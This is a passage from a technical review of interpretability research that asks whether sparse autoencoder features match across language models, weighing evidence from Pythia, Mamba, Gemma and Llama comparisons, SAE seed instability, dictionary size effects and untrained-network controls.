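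A perfect match would score 1. Retraining only the SAEs lowers the score by 0.194, retraining the model lowers it by another 0.081, and changing the architecture lowers it by another 0.044. If we treat these losses as additive, about 60% of the shortfall between Pythia and Mamba appears even when both sets of SAEs describe the same model. The practical maximum is therefore about 0.806, and the Pythia-Mamba score of 0.681 is 0.125 below it.

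Wang and colleagues also compared scores latent by latent. For more than 60% of Pythia's latents, the best correlation in Mamba was within 0.05 of the best correlation in the second Pythia. They regard this as strong evidence that features are universal across architectures. It is good evidence that replacing attention with Mamba's design changes the matches very little, but it doesn't explain why the features match. All three models were trained on the Pile with the same tokenizer, and that overlap could keep the scores high whatever the architecture.

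The researchers repeated the comparison under other conditions:

| Setting | Pythia and Mamba | Two Pythia models | Two sets of SAEs on one Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment, on web-based text from SlimPajama | 0.681 | 0.725 | 0.806 |
| Web pages from OpenWebText | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Computer code from GitHub | 0.745 | 0.782 | 0.806 |
| Dictionaries twice as large | 0.701 | 0.733 | 0.795 |
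| Half the sparsity penalty | 0.673 | 0.717 | 0.800 |
| Twice the sparsity penalty | 0.720 | 0.766 | 0.833 |
| TopK SAEs | 0.643 | 0.680 | 0.726 |
| Models with 2.8 billion parameters | 0.792 | 0.847 | 0.878 |

The three scores are in the same order in every row, and changing the architecture never lowers the score by more than 0.055. The scores themselves vary much more. The average for Pythia and Mamba ranges from 0.643 to 0.792, and some of that variation comes from changing the SAEs or the test text while the models stay the same, so no single number should be treated as *the* similarity between Pythia and Mamba. The larger models score higher, but two sets of SAEs trained on one larger model also score higher, so greater similarity between the models may not fully explain the increase.

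The choice of text also explains why there are two sets of headline figures. Wang and colleagues' October 2024 preprint used OpenWebText and reported averages of 0.74, 0.76 and 0.81, with more than 30% of latents above 0.95. The main experiment in the published version uses SlimPajama.

The published version also reports some similarity between the neurons of Pythia and the corresponding units in Mamba, whereas the preprint described almost no sign of it. The published average is 0.291, well below the score for latents but nearly four times the 0.078 for random units.

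Match scores also depend on which model's latents are being matched. Mamba's latents averaged 0.74 when matched to Pythia's, compared with 0.68 in the other direction. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to Mamba's larger share of simple latents, which are easier to match. RWKV, a third design that combines ideas from transformers and recurrent networks, matched Pythia less closely than Mamba did, so the evidence for universality across architectures is uneven. Pythia's latents averaged 0.61 when matched to RWKV's, and RWKV's averaged only 0.49 when matched to Pythia's. The preprint suggests that the training of the SAEs, or some unknown factor, may explain RWKV's lower scores.

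Matching latents also tended to be at the same relative depth in both models. The search covered all of Mamba's layers, but the match for a latent from layer 4 of Pythia's 12, for example, was most likely to be around layer 8 of Mamba's 24. Random matching would not produce this pattern. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that language models are stretched versions of one common structure. A more modest explanation is that both networks start from the current token and end with a prediction of the next one, so their early layers are closer to the input and their late layers closer to the output, regardless of what the middle layers do.

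### The simplest latents match best

Wang and colleagues inspected the matched pairs and found that correlations close to 1 typically belonged to latents for single tokens, such as a suffix, a digit or a punctuation mark. A correlation of 0.95 may therefore show only that two models respond to the same token, not that they share a broader concept. Latents for broader themes mostly scored between 0.3 and 0.8, and most latents below about 0.2 had no recognisable meaning.

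Among their examples, two latents for the phrase "more or less" correlated at 0.83, and two for the word "in" before a place or time correlated at 0.68. A Pythia latent for kinds of intellectual works, such as hymns and treatises, correlated at only 0.36 with a Mamba latent for words related to books, videos and events.

To test the pattern more widely, the researchers asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to rate the complexity of each latent based on the ten passages that activated it most. A latent for an opening bracket would get the lowest rating, and one for "feelings of togetherness" the highest. Simpler latents tended to have better matches in both Mamba and the second Pythia. However, the ratings are rough, as they accounted for only 29% of the variation in human experts' ratings of 64 latents.

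Low scores for complex latents may reflect only the differences in strength described above, or the models may represent different things. Wang and colleagues could not distinguish these cases, so they could not identify any feature specific to one architecture.

One result suggests that complex latents score lower partly because the models themselves differ. Complexity was less strongly related to the scores when both sets of SAEs were trained on the same Pythia model, and the simplest latents even scored lower on average than slightly more complex ones. If complex latents scored poorly only because SAEs capture them inconsistently, the decline should have been just as clear in this comparison.

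A matched pair of latents for a comma is weak evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, for the same reason that the "pone" pair is. Matches between latents for complex themes would be more informative, but their scores are lower and more ambiguous.

### Do matched latents have similar positions?

Lan and colleagues asked whether latents that are active together also have similar relations to each other within each model. They compared two sizes of Pythia, several versions of Google's Gemma and two versions of Meta's Llama, using the SVCCA and RSA scores explained above. For almost every pair of layers after the first, the matched latents scored significantly higher than shuffled pairs. Three of the results show how widely the scores vary:

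| Models | Pairs kept | SVCCA | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1-2B and its instruction-tuned version, layer 12 of both | about 50% | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 11, and Gemma-2-9B, layer 21 | typically 20% | 0.70 | 0.195 |
| Llama 3-8B-Instruct and Llama 3.1-8B, layer 25 of both | 7% | 0.30 | not given |

For the two Gemma-2 models, shuffled pairs scored close to 0 on both measures. The middle layers had the highest scores in most comparisons. For instance, layers 2 and 3 of the smaller Pythia were most similar to layers 4 to 7 of the larger one, which has twice as many layers.

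For one pair of Pythia layers, only 1,880 of 32,768 pairs (about 6%) remained after filtering. Many latents drop out because several match the same latent in the other model. For layer 1 of both Pythia models, 23,600 pairs remained after the researchers removed latents for punctuation and similar tokens. Only 7,553 remained once each latent could have just one partner, so the two dictionaries are evidently far from matching one to one.

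Closely related models don't always score highly. Two successive versions of Llama scored less than half as high as two Gemma-2 models of very different sizes. However, the Llama comparison used a late layer, where scores are usually lower. Its two SAEs also differed in design, and one had twice as many latents as the other. We therefore can't tell how much of the low score reflects the Llama models themselves.

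### Why a high SVCCA score is weaker than it sounds

SVCCA can give a high score when two models' feature spaces agree in only a small part of their arrangement, because it discards some directions and scores only the rest. The same latents that scored 0.70 on SVCCA scored 0.195 on RSA, so the SVCCA score does not mean that the two spaces agree by 70%.

For example, suppose the matched latents in each model are spread over 100 independent directions. Each matched pair has the same position along one direction and unrelated positions along the other 99. The shared direction has six times the variance of each of the others, so it accounts for about 6% of the total variance (6/105). If SVCCA keeps only this direction, its score is a perfect 1. RSA uses distances in the full space, and its score is only about 0.19 if the positions follow a normal distribution.

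The Gemma-2 models may not be arranged like this, but their scores are compatible with the models matching in only a similarly small part of the space. The averages for shuffled pairs also suggest that the SVCCA calculation kept very few directions. It is safer to conclude that some broad distinctions between latents appear in both models. For instance, two models might both separate words about time from words about people, but differ in which time words they represent most similarly.

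Differences between separately trained SAEs may lower RSA scores for any pair of models, so a low score doesn't prove that the models differ. Gemma-1-2B and its instruction-tuned version scored only 0.25, even though instruction tuning usually changes a model modestly. Next to that result, a score of 0.195 between models of different sizes seems less weak, although the two scores come from different generations of Gemma.

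Lan and colleagues claim that language models learn weakly universal features, whose relations to each other are similar across models, and that SAEs can capture some of them, though inconsistently. Their abstract introduces the universality hypothesis as the claim that models converge towards similar representations, but they say in an appendix that, unlike Huh and colleagues, they do not claim that models converge on universal features. They also say that many parts of the feature spaces are dissimilar, though limitations of the SAEs might be responsible. They found very little similarity between a trained Pythia and a copy with randomised weights.

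### Groups of related concepts

Lan and colleagues also tested smaller groups of latents. They used GPT-4 to list words for concepts such as emotions and countries, then removed ambiguous words by hand. A latent joined a group if one of those words was among its five strongest tokens. The table gives results for layer 3 of the smaller Pythia and layer 5 of the larger one, and for layer 12 of Gemma-1-2B and layer 14 of Gemma-2-2B:

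| Group | Latents in the Pythia comparison | Pythia SVCCA | Pythia RSA | Gemma SVCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Nature | 46 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 | 0.10 | 0.39 (not significant) |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.60 |

All the Pythia scores are significantly higher than those of shuffled pairs. The groups also scored higher than random sets of the same number of latents, which suggests that latents for related words have especially similar arrangements. But most of the RSA scores are low. Countries have the second-highest SVCCA score in the Pythia comparison but nearly the lowest RSA score.

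Month names are an exception, with an RSA score of 0.76. The group has 32 latents for 12 months, so several must respond to the same month. If those latents lie close together in both models, this alone could explain part of the high score.

The group names can also be misleading. In the smaller Pythia, the most common words in the emotions group were "free" and "pain", with four latents each. A latent that responds to "free" might track price or political freedom rather than an emotion. The results are therefore about latents that respond to words on a list, and some of these latents may not represent the concept their group is named after.

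### A second study of Gemma-2

*Semantic Convergence* applied the same method to Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B and obtained similar results. The highest SVCCA score was 0.73, between layer 14 of the smaller model and layer 19 of the larger, and the highest RSA score was 0.22. Average SVCCA scores for shuffled pairs ranged from 0.005 to 0.034. Scores were again highest in the middle layers, where most SVCCA scores were between 0.64 and 0.71. They fell to about 0.35 in the early layers and 0.37 in the last layer tested.

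This supports the view that the calculation is reliable, but it adds little independent evidence of universality, because Lan and colleagues had already compared the same two models. The paper nevertheless concludes that universality is a structural property of the Gemma family. It also suggests that researchers could build interpretability tools on the smaller model and use them unchanged on the larger one. Similar positions among selected latents don't justify reusing tools this way, since a tool may depend on latents that have no match.

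The new part of the study merges groups of concepts. The SVCCA score was 0.62 for emotions and time and 0.63 for nature and people, but only 0.03 for countries and people, lower than the shuffled average of 0.13. The paper suggests that the models are unlikely to group countries with people during training. But the two high scores came from comparing layer 10 of both models, while the low score came from comparing layer 10 with layer 19, so the choice of layers could be responsible.

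The researchers also joined words from different groups into phrases, such as "happy child", but had the resources to test only phrases that combined emotions with time. These scored 0.53 between layer 6 of the smaller model and layer 10 of the larger, compared with 0.02 for shuffled pairs. Phrases test complex features better than single words do, but one combination is too few to support a general conclusion.

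### Where in the network are models most alike?

The studies disagree about how similar early layers are because they measure different things. Wang and colleagues found the highest correlations between features in Pythia's early layers, and the correlations declined with depth. But Lan and colleagues found no significant similarity in how features are arranged in the first layer of any model, even when they compared it with another model's first layer. They suggest that this layer may contain few meaningful features.

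*Semantic Convergence* found the same contrast within one pair of models. Its SVCCA and RSA scores were highest in the middle layers, while the correlations between matched latents were highest in the early and late layers, for example when comparing layer 2 of both models, or layer 22 of the smaller model with layer 39 of the larger.

The complexity results partly explain this. Early layers contain many latents for single tokens, which are easy to match by activity even if the models place those tokens differently in relation to others. Anyone claiming that two models have similar features should therefore specify whether they mean similar activity or similar relations between features.

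### Similar models and one tokenizer

The models in these studies are small, and most of the pairs are closely related. The largest has 9 billion parameters, and Wang and colleagues used none above 2.8 billion. Bricken and colleagues compared two models of the same design. In the other two studies, which covered Gemma, Pythia and Llama, both models in each pair came from the same developer, and some pairs were a model and its fine-tuned version.

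Pythia, Mamba and RWKV are the only models here with different architectures, and all three were trained on the Pile. No pair of models had both different developers and different training text. Comparing such a pair would be a much stronger test of independence.

Each pair of models also shared a tokenizer, which matching by activity normally requires. Lan and colleagues tried matching latents by meaning instead, which worked in some cases but not consistently. Their main results, like those of the other studies, do not show how many matches would remain if the two models split text into different tokens.

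## How much of the mismatch comes from the autoencoders?

When a latent in one model has no match in another, the second model may lack the feature, or it may have the feature but its SAE divides the activations differently. Training two SAEs on the same model helps separate these explanations, because any mismatch must then come from the SAEs. Wang and colleagues ran this kind of test and got a score of 0.806 for retrained SAEs.

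### Two dictionaries for one model

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of an MLP (a block of neurons) in Pythia-160M. The SAEs received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the random seed for their starting weights. Only 42% of latents counted as shared under the researchers' double matching rule, which requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

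The researchers then trained seven more SAEs on the Pythia block. On average, about 35% of the latents in one SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as the number of SAEs grew, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

Many unmatched latents still had a clear meaning. The researchers asked a Llama model to explain each latent, then tested how well the explanation predicted when the latent was active. Guessing would score 0.5. One latent tracked abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865. Its assigned partner in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words, and the cosine similarity between the two was 0.10. Latents that recurred in more SAEs had better explanations on average, but a significant fraction of those found in only one SAE also scored well. If the two SAEs had come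 from different models, a researcher might have concluded that one model had no feature for these country names.

Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the many local minima in the SAE's loss. Training starts from weights set by the seed and adjusts them to reduce the loss, so two seeds can lead to different solutions.

### One plane, two sets of axes

An example shows how two different solutions can be equally good. Suppose a model stores six features in one plane, in directions 60 degrees apart, and every token has exactly one of them at strength 1. Two SAEs, A and B, have three latents each. A's decoder directions lie at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and B's lie at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each encoder uses the same directions as its decoder, with zero offsets, as in the earlier toy example.

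SAE A copies the feature at 0 degrees perfectly, with strengths of 1, 0 and 0. The feature at 60 degrees falls midway between two latents, so the strengths are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The copy points the right way but is half the correct length, which gives a squared error of 0.25. Over all six features, the average squared error is 0.125 and the total strength is always 1. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss is 0.225.

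SAE B perfectly copies the three features that SAE A copies badly, and vice versa, so its loss is also 0.225. The training objective favours neither solution, so the seed determines which one emerges.

Every latent in SAE A is 60 degrees from the nearest latents in SAE B, a cosine of 0.5, so no pair matches under the 0.7 rule. The activity of these pairs correlates at only 0.4. Yet both SAEs describe the same six features of the same model, and both sets of directions span the same plane, so comparing the planes would show perfect agreement.

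Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tested a larger version of this idea. They created 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of them confined to a single plane, and made each activation the sum of eight features. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 features outside the plane almost perfectly. Latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared in another SAE only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs agreed on the plane itself far better than chance.

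### Which latents reappear?

For a real model, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 latents, of which 64 could be active on any token, and again only the starting weights differed. For latent $i$ of one SAE, with decoder direction $d_i$, they estimated the probability of reappearance as

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(d_i, d_j^{(k)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big\}$$

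Here $d_j^{(k)}$ is a decoder direction from the $k$-th of the other SAEs, and the bracketed term equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A latent with a close counterpart in 76 of the 95 other SAEs has a probability of 0.8. The researchers call a latent stable if its probability is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. About half the latents were stable and about a tenth were unstable.

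The average probability was about 0.75, so about 75% of latents should have a counterpart in any one other SAE. This is far above Paulo and Belrose's 42%, but they trained their SAEs on the output of an MLP in a different model, used a dictionary twice as large, and also required the encoder weights to match. The rate of disagreement evidently depends on the setting, so researchers who compare models need to measure it for their own SAEs.

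Gerasimov and colleagues next tested how much the unstable latents matter. They removed groups of latents from the SAE's copy of the activations and substituted the altered copy for the originals inside GPT-2. Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To more than offset this difference, the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the unstable latents still barely reduced the accuracy of the copy and only modestly worsened GPT-2's predictions, while removing the stable ones did much more damage. Counting every latent equally may therefore exaggerate how much two SAEs disagree. Weighting latents by their strength, as Suvorikova and colleagues do, should reduce this problem.

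Stable and unstable latents also respond to different things. Among latents with good automatic explanations, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of the explanations for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4% of the explanations for unstable latents and 32% of those for stable ones. A typical unstable latent responds to words that start with "Tor", and a typical stable one responds to "no longer" and similar phrases.

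This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' comparison of two sets of SAEs for the same Pythia model, where the simplest latents did not match best. It also strengthens the case that complex latents match poorly between Pythia and Mamba partly because the models differ. However, Gerasimov and colleagues examined explanations for only one layer of GPT-2.

### Do the unstable latents share a subspace?

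In the plane example, the latents differed but spanned the same subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2, where the main directions of variation among one SAE's unstable latents also accounted for most of the variation among another's. A classifier trained to recognise one SAE's unstable latents from their decoder directions worked about equally well on another SAE.

The shared region is broad, however. Unstable latents effectively filled 59–65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable latents. A random 500-dimensional subspace would capture about 65% of an average vector's squared length, so finding a region this large twice is less surprising than finding the same plane twice. The classifier is better evidence, because a broad region alone would not be enough for it to identify the unstable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues accept that different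 choices of axes may not explain every unstable latent.

### The design of the SAE

Some designs produce much more repeatable dictionaries than others. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several at the same layer of GPT-2, with 16,384 latents in each:

| SAE design | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
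| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Paulo and Belrose also found that ReLU SAEs overlapped more than TopK SAEs, and that TopK SAEs overlapped less when they allowed more active latents. In the table, the ReLU SAE is the most stable but reproduces the activations least accurately. Its stability doesn't show that its latents correspond to the model's features, because an SAE is also stable if training produces the same errors from every seed.

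When Gerasimov and colleagues increased training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell and then levelled off at about 8%.

The evidence on dictionary size is mixed. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlapped less, and concluded that SAEs seem to diverge as they grow. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same at layer 7 of Pythia-160M, where the unstable share rose from 6% to 47% as the dictionary grew from 16,384 to 65,536 latents. But at layer 4 of GPT-2, the same increase in dictionary size reduced the unstable share from 22% to 9%. The plane example suggests one way a larger dictionary could reduce instability, since an SAE with six latents could give each of the six features its own direction.

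### When dictionaries differ in size

These comparisons used pairs of SAEs with equal numbers of latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs of different sizes. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 latents each, then added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measured the effect on the smaller SAE's accuracy. If accuracy improved, the added latent carried information that the smaller SAE had missed, and if it fell, the latent duplicated something already there. Latents whose highest cosine similarity to any latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 tended to improve accuracy.

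By that threshold, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the larger SAE were missing from the SAE with 768. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. When this latent was active, the smaller SAE's error was 0.589 higher than usual, compared with 0.293 for the larger SAE. GPT-2's activations contained this information, but the smaller SAE had no latent for it.

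Larger dictionaries can also merge features. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six latents, one for each colour and shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger SAE might learn nine, one for each combination, and use only one. If the directions for "blue" and "square" are at right angles and both have strength 1, separate latents have a total strength of 2, while a single "blue square" latent needs only $\sqrt{2}$ (about 1.41). The L1 penalty is therefore lower for the merged latent, even if the model represents colour and shape separately.

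If all nine combinations are equally common, "blue" in the small dictionary correlates at only 0.5 with "blue square" in the large one, and no other latent there matches it better. None of the six features would therefore have a strong match in an activity comparison, even though both SAEs reconstruct the activations perfectly.

Merging seems to occur in practice. Leask and colleagues trained a further SAE on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents, to test whether they could be split into simpler parts. The latent for Albert Einstein split into parts for scientists, famous people, German, astronomy and words starting with a capital E, among others. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. However, the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder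 directions.

Leask and colleagues conclude that there is probably no single dictionary size at which an SAE finds a complete list of indivisible features. This complicates comparisons between models, even when their dictionaries are the same size. If the larger model has more features, its dictionary may describe it more coarsely.

### How SAEs can hide similarity

Post-hoc matching usually understates how much two models have in common, because SAEs with different seeds or dictionary sizes learn different latents even when trained on the same model. Suppose two SAEs on one model share 42% of their latents, and SAEs on two different models share 30% by an equally strict rule. The two models then show about 70% of the overlap that identical models would.

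This ratio is only a rough guide, because the latents that fail to recur within a model may not be the ones that fail to match between models. The decoder-based results also don't apply exactly to comparisons based on activity. For two GPT-2 SAEs, Leask and colleagues found that decoder similarity and activity similarity were closely related when the decoder cosine was above 0.5, but Suvorikova and colleagues proved that the two can differ.

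Researchers might do better to train several SAEs on each model and match only the latents that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from different seeds, removed near-duplicates and built a new SAE from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. Comparing such SAEs would remove much of the disagreement due to seeds. It would also leave out latents that are hard to match, so researchers would need to report how much of each model's activity the remaining latents cover.

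### How SAEs can create similarity

SAEs can also make two models look more similar than they are, and this error is harder to detect. Researchers usually train both SAEs with the same design, dictionary size and sparsity penalty, often on the same text. If these choices favour merging "blue" with "square", both SAEs may learn a "blue square" latent. The two latents would match well even if one model combines colour and shape and the other keeps them separate. The match would show that both models carry information about blue squares, but not that they represent them with the same features.

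Retraining the SAEs on one model doesn't reveal what the recipe contributes, because the new SAEs share the same recipe. Using different SAE designs for the two models would be a better test, provided the researchers also measured how well those designs agree on a single model. Training SAEs on networks with random weights is another way to find out what the recipe contributes.

Starting SAEs from the same seed can also make their latents match. Gemma Scope is Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in it started from the same seed. They think this probably explains why Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov could match latents between adjacent layers of Gemma 2.

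The risk is greatest when both SAEs describe the same layer, neighbouring layers or two versions of one model, because the activations then have the same number of dimensions and largely the same axes. Two latents that start in the same direction could therefore end training in similar directions, even if different seeds would have separated them. If such a pair is used to estimate how well SAEs agree on one model, the estimated ceiling could be too high.

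A shared seed is less likely to inflate the measured similarity in comparisons of Gemma-2-2B with Gemma-2-9B, such as those by Lan and colleagues and in *Semantic Convergence*. The two models have residual streams of different widths and unrelated axes, so the same seed doesn't give their SAEs meaningfully similar starting directions. Some inflation is still possible, and retraining one model's SAEs from a new seed would show how much there is.

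### Could researchers match neurons instead?

Comparing neurons directly would avoid all these problems with SAEs. Researchers moved away from neurons because many seemed to carry several unrelated features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) challenges that view with its finding that MLP neurons describe a language model as sparsely as SAE latents do.

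In October 2026, Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that superposition was the wrong explanation for the messy neurons in early image models. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and the estimate preliminary. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed with a technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, and also found that neurons can be described concisely and that their activity is predictable.

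Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% depends on what counts as one thing.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined neurons' effects on the model's output. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in a Llama model promotes the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. The inputs that activate it are unrelated, but it makes the same contribution to the output. Matching neurons by activity alone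 might therefore miss similarities in what they do.

Neurons matched poorly across models in the tests by Gurnee and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, but those tests used small, older models. Cammarata argues that newer architectures have made neurons easier to interpret, so it would be worthwhile to repeat the tests on current models. However, a neuron that is easy to interpret may still have no counterpart in another model.

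Even then, models of different sizes might divide the same concepts differently. When Cammarata trained image models across a 300-fold range of sizes, the smaller ones had neurons for broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars. Matching neurons instead of SAE features would remove the effects of the SAE's seed and recipe, but one-to-one matching would still miss the similarity between one broad neuron and several specific ones.

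## Would untrained networks produce matching features too?

Matches can also come from the text that researchers pass through both models. If the statistics of that text are enough to produce latents, two networks that have learned nothing could still match. Researchers can test this with untrained networks, whose weights are random.

### How one word becomes a matching latent

A language model first looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. In an untrained network the embeddings are random, but a token has the same one every time it appears. Random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly at right angles. If a network has 512 dimensions, like the smallest Pythia, and every embedding is scaled to length one, the dot product between the embeddings for "small" and another token is typically about $1/\sqrt{512}$, or 0.04, above or below zero. With a vocabulary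 of 50,000 tokens, even the largest of these products is usually below 0.2.

Suppose an SAE has a latent whose encoder direction is the embedding for "small" and whose offset is −0.5. On "small", its strength is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. On any other token, the product minus 0.5 is negative, so ReLU returns zero. The latent is therefore active only on "small", even though the network is untrained.

A second untrained network has different embeddings, but its SAE can learn the same detector from that network's vector for "small". If the word appears 30 times in 30,000 tokens, both latents are active on those 30 tokens and no others. Each latent has the same strength every time it is active, so their correlation is exactly 1.

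Later layers mix in information about earlier tokens, which makes the strength vary from one occurrence to the next. Suppose that in both networks the strength on "small" has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, and that it varies independently in the two. Unless the word makes up a large share of the text, the correlation is then approximately

$$r \approx \frac{1}{1 + (s/\mu)^2}$$

If the strength varies by 20% of its mean, the correlation is still 0.96. If it varies by 50%, the correlation is 0.80.

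A dictionary of 32,768 latents can't give each of 50,000 tokens its own latent, so two SAEs will match only if they give latents to the same tokens. They probably would, because the loss counts every occurrence of a token and the text determines how often each token occurs. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tested four SAE designs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some far more common than others. Each design explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, and TopK recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

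### Random transformers have interpretable latents

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions:

- the model's own initial weights, saved before training began
- new random weights, with the same mean and variance in each matrix as in the trained model
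- new random weights everywhere except in the embeddings, which stayed as trained

A fourth version, the control, kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared, so "small" would never have the same vector twice.

The researchers sampled 100 latents from each SAE and scored automatic explanations of them, much as Paulo and Belrose did. In many settings, the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones, while the control stayed near chance. The gap between random and trained networks was larger in the smallest models. High scores therefore depended more on each token having a consistent vector than on anything the network had learned.

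In random versions of the largest model, Heap and colleagues found latents for "small", "tasks", "papers" and "trainers". Other latents responded to a token shared by otherwise unrelated words. One responded to "Stark" in Starkville, Tony Stark and the name of a lighting company, and another to "lat" in the web address of the *Los Angeles Times*, in "superlativeness" and in the surname Dovlatov.

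Bricken and colleagues had seen something similar after shuffling the weights of their one-layer transformer. Many of the latents responded to a single token, such as "span" or "nature". The shuffled network's latents even had a higher median automatic score than the trained network's, because single-token latents are easy to explain.

Heap and colleagues suggest two mechanisms. One is that random networks preserve sparse structure that is already in their input. Suppose the input is $x = Dz$, where $z$ lists the strengths of many features, nearly all zero, and the columns of $D$ are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

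$$Wx = (WD)z$$

A random matrix changes the directions but not the strengths in $z$, so two networks with different random matrices would pass on the same $z$. SAEs that recovered it would match perfectly by activity. Real networks are not purely linear, so this is only a guide to what might happen.

The other mechanism is that random networks make their input sparser. When the researchers passed word vectors through a small random network, SAEs could reconstruct the output more sparsely than the original vectors. However, any structure a network adds depends on its own weights, so this mechanism is less likely to make two networks' features match. Heap and colleagues leave open which mechanism matters more in transformers.

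### Where trained networks differ

Automatic scores hid a clear difference between trained and random networks. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

$$H = -\sum_w p_w \log p_w$$

where $p_w$ is the share of the latent's total strength that falls on token $w$ in its most strongly activating passages. A latent that is active only on "small" has an entropy of 0. With logarithms to base 2, one that is equally active on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3.

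In trained networks, the average entropy rose with depth, as latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. In random networks, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. Some latents in the random networks covered many tokens, but these tended to have poor explanations. Only the trained networks had latents that both covered many tokens and were well explained.

Heap and colleagues claim only that average scores can miss whatever extra SAEs learn from trained transformers, not that SAEs learn nothing extra. They also did not match latents between networks, so their results show that untrained networks can yield candidates for matching, but not how many would match.

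### Random parts in the SAE

Korznikov and colleagues used trained language models but made parts of the SAE random. In one version, they froze the decoder directions at random values. In another, they froze the encoder weights, so training could adjust only the decoder and the thresholds at which latents become active. In a third, the decoder directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

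The table gives their results for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using BatchTopK SAEs, a variant of TopK that limits the number of active latents across a batch of tokens. Concept detection measures how accurately a classifier can recognise a concept, such as positive sentiment, from the single most relevant latent. Guessing would score 0.5. Fact editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact without altering others, for example by making the model place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French.

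| SAE | Variance explained | Concept detection | Fact editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The SAE whose decoder stayed near its random initial values also scored 0.88 on automatic interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current metrics are not enough to establish that an SAE has found meaningful features.

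However, across the models and layers tested, fully trained SAEs had significantly better reconstruction than the random ones in all 30 comparisons, better concept detection in 21 and better fact editing in 20. Of the three random versions, the one with the best reconstruction was also less random than it sounds, because its encoder was free to learn and each latent could move a long way towards a feature. A direction can have a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and still have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that point, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$.

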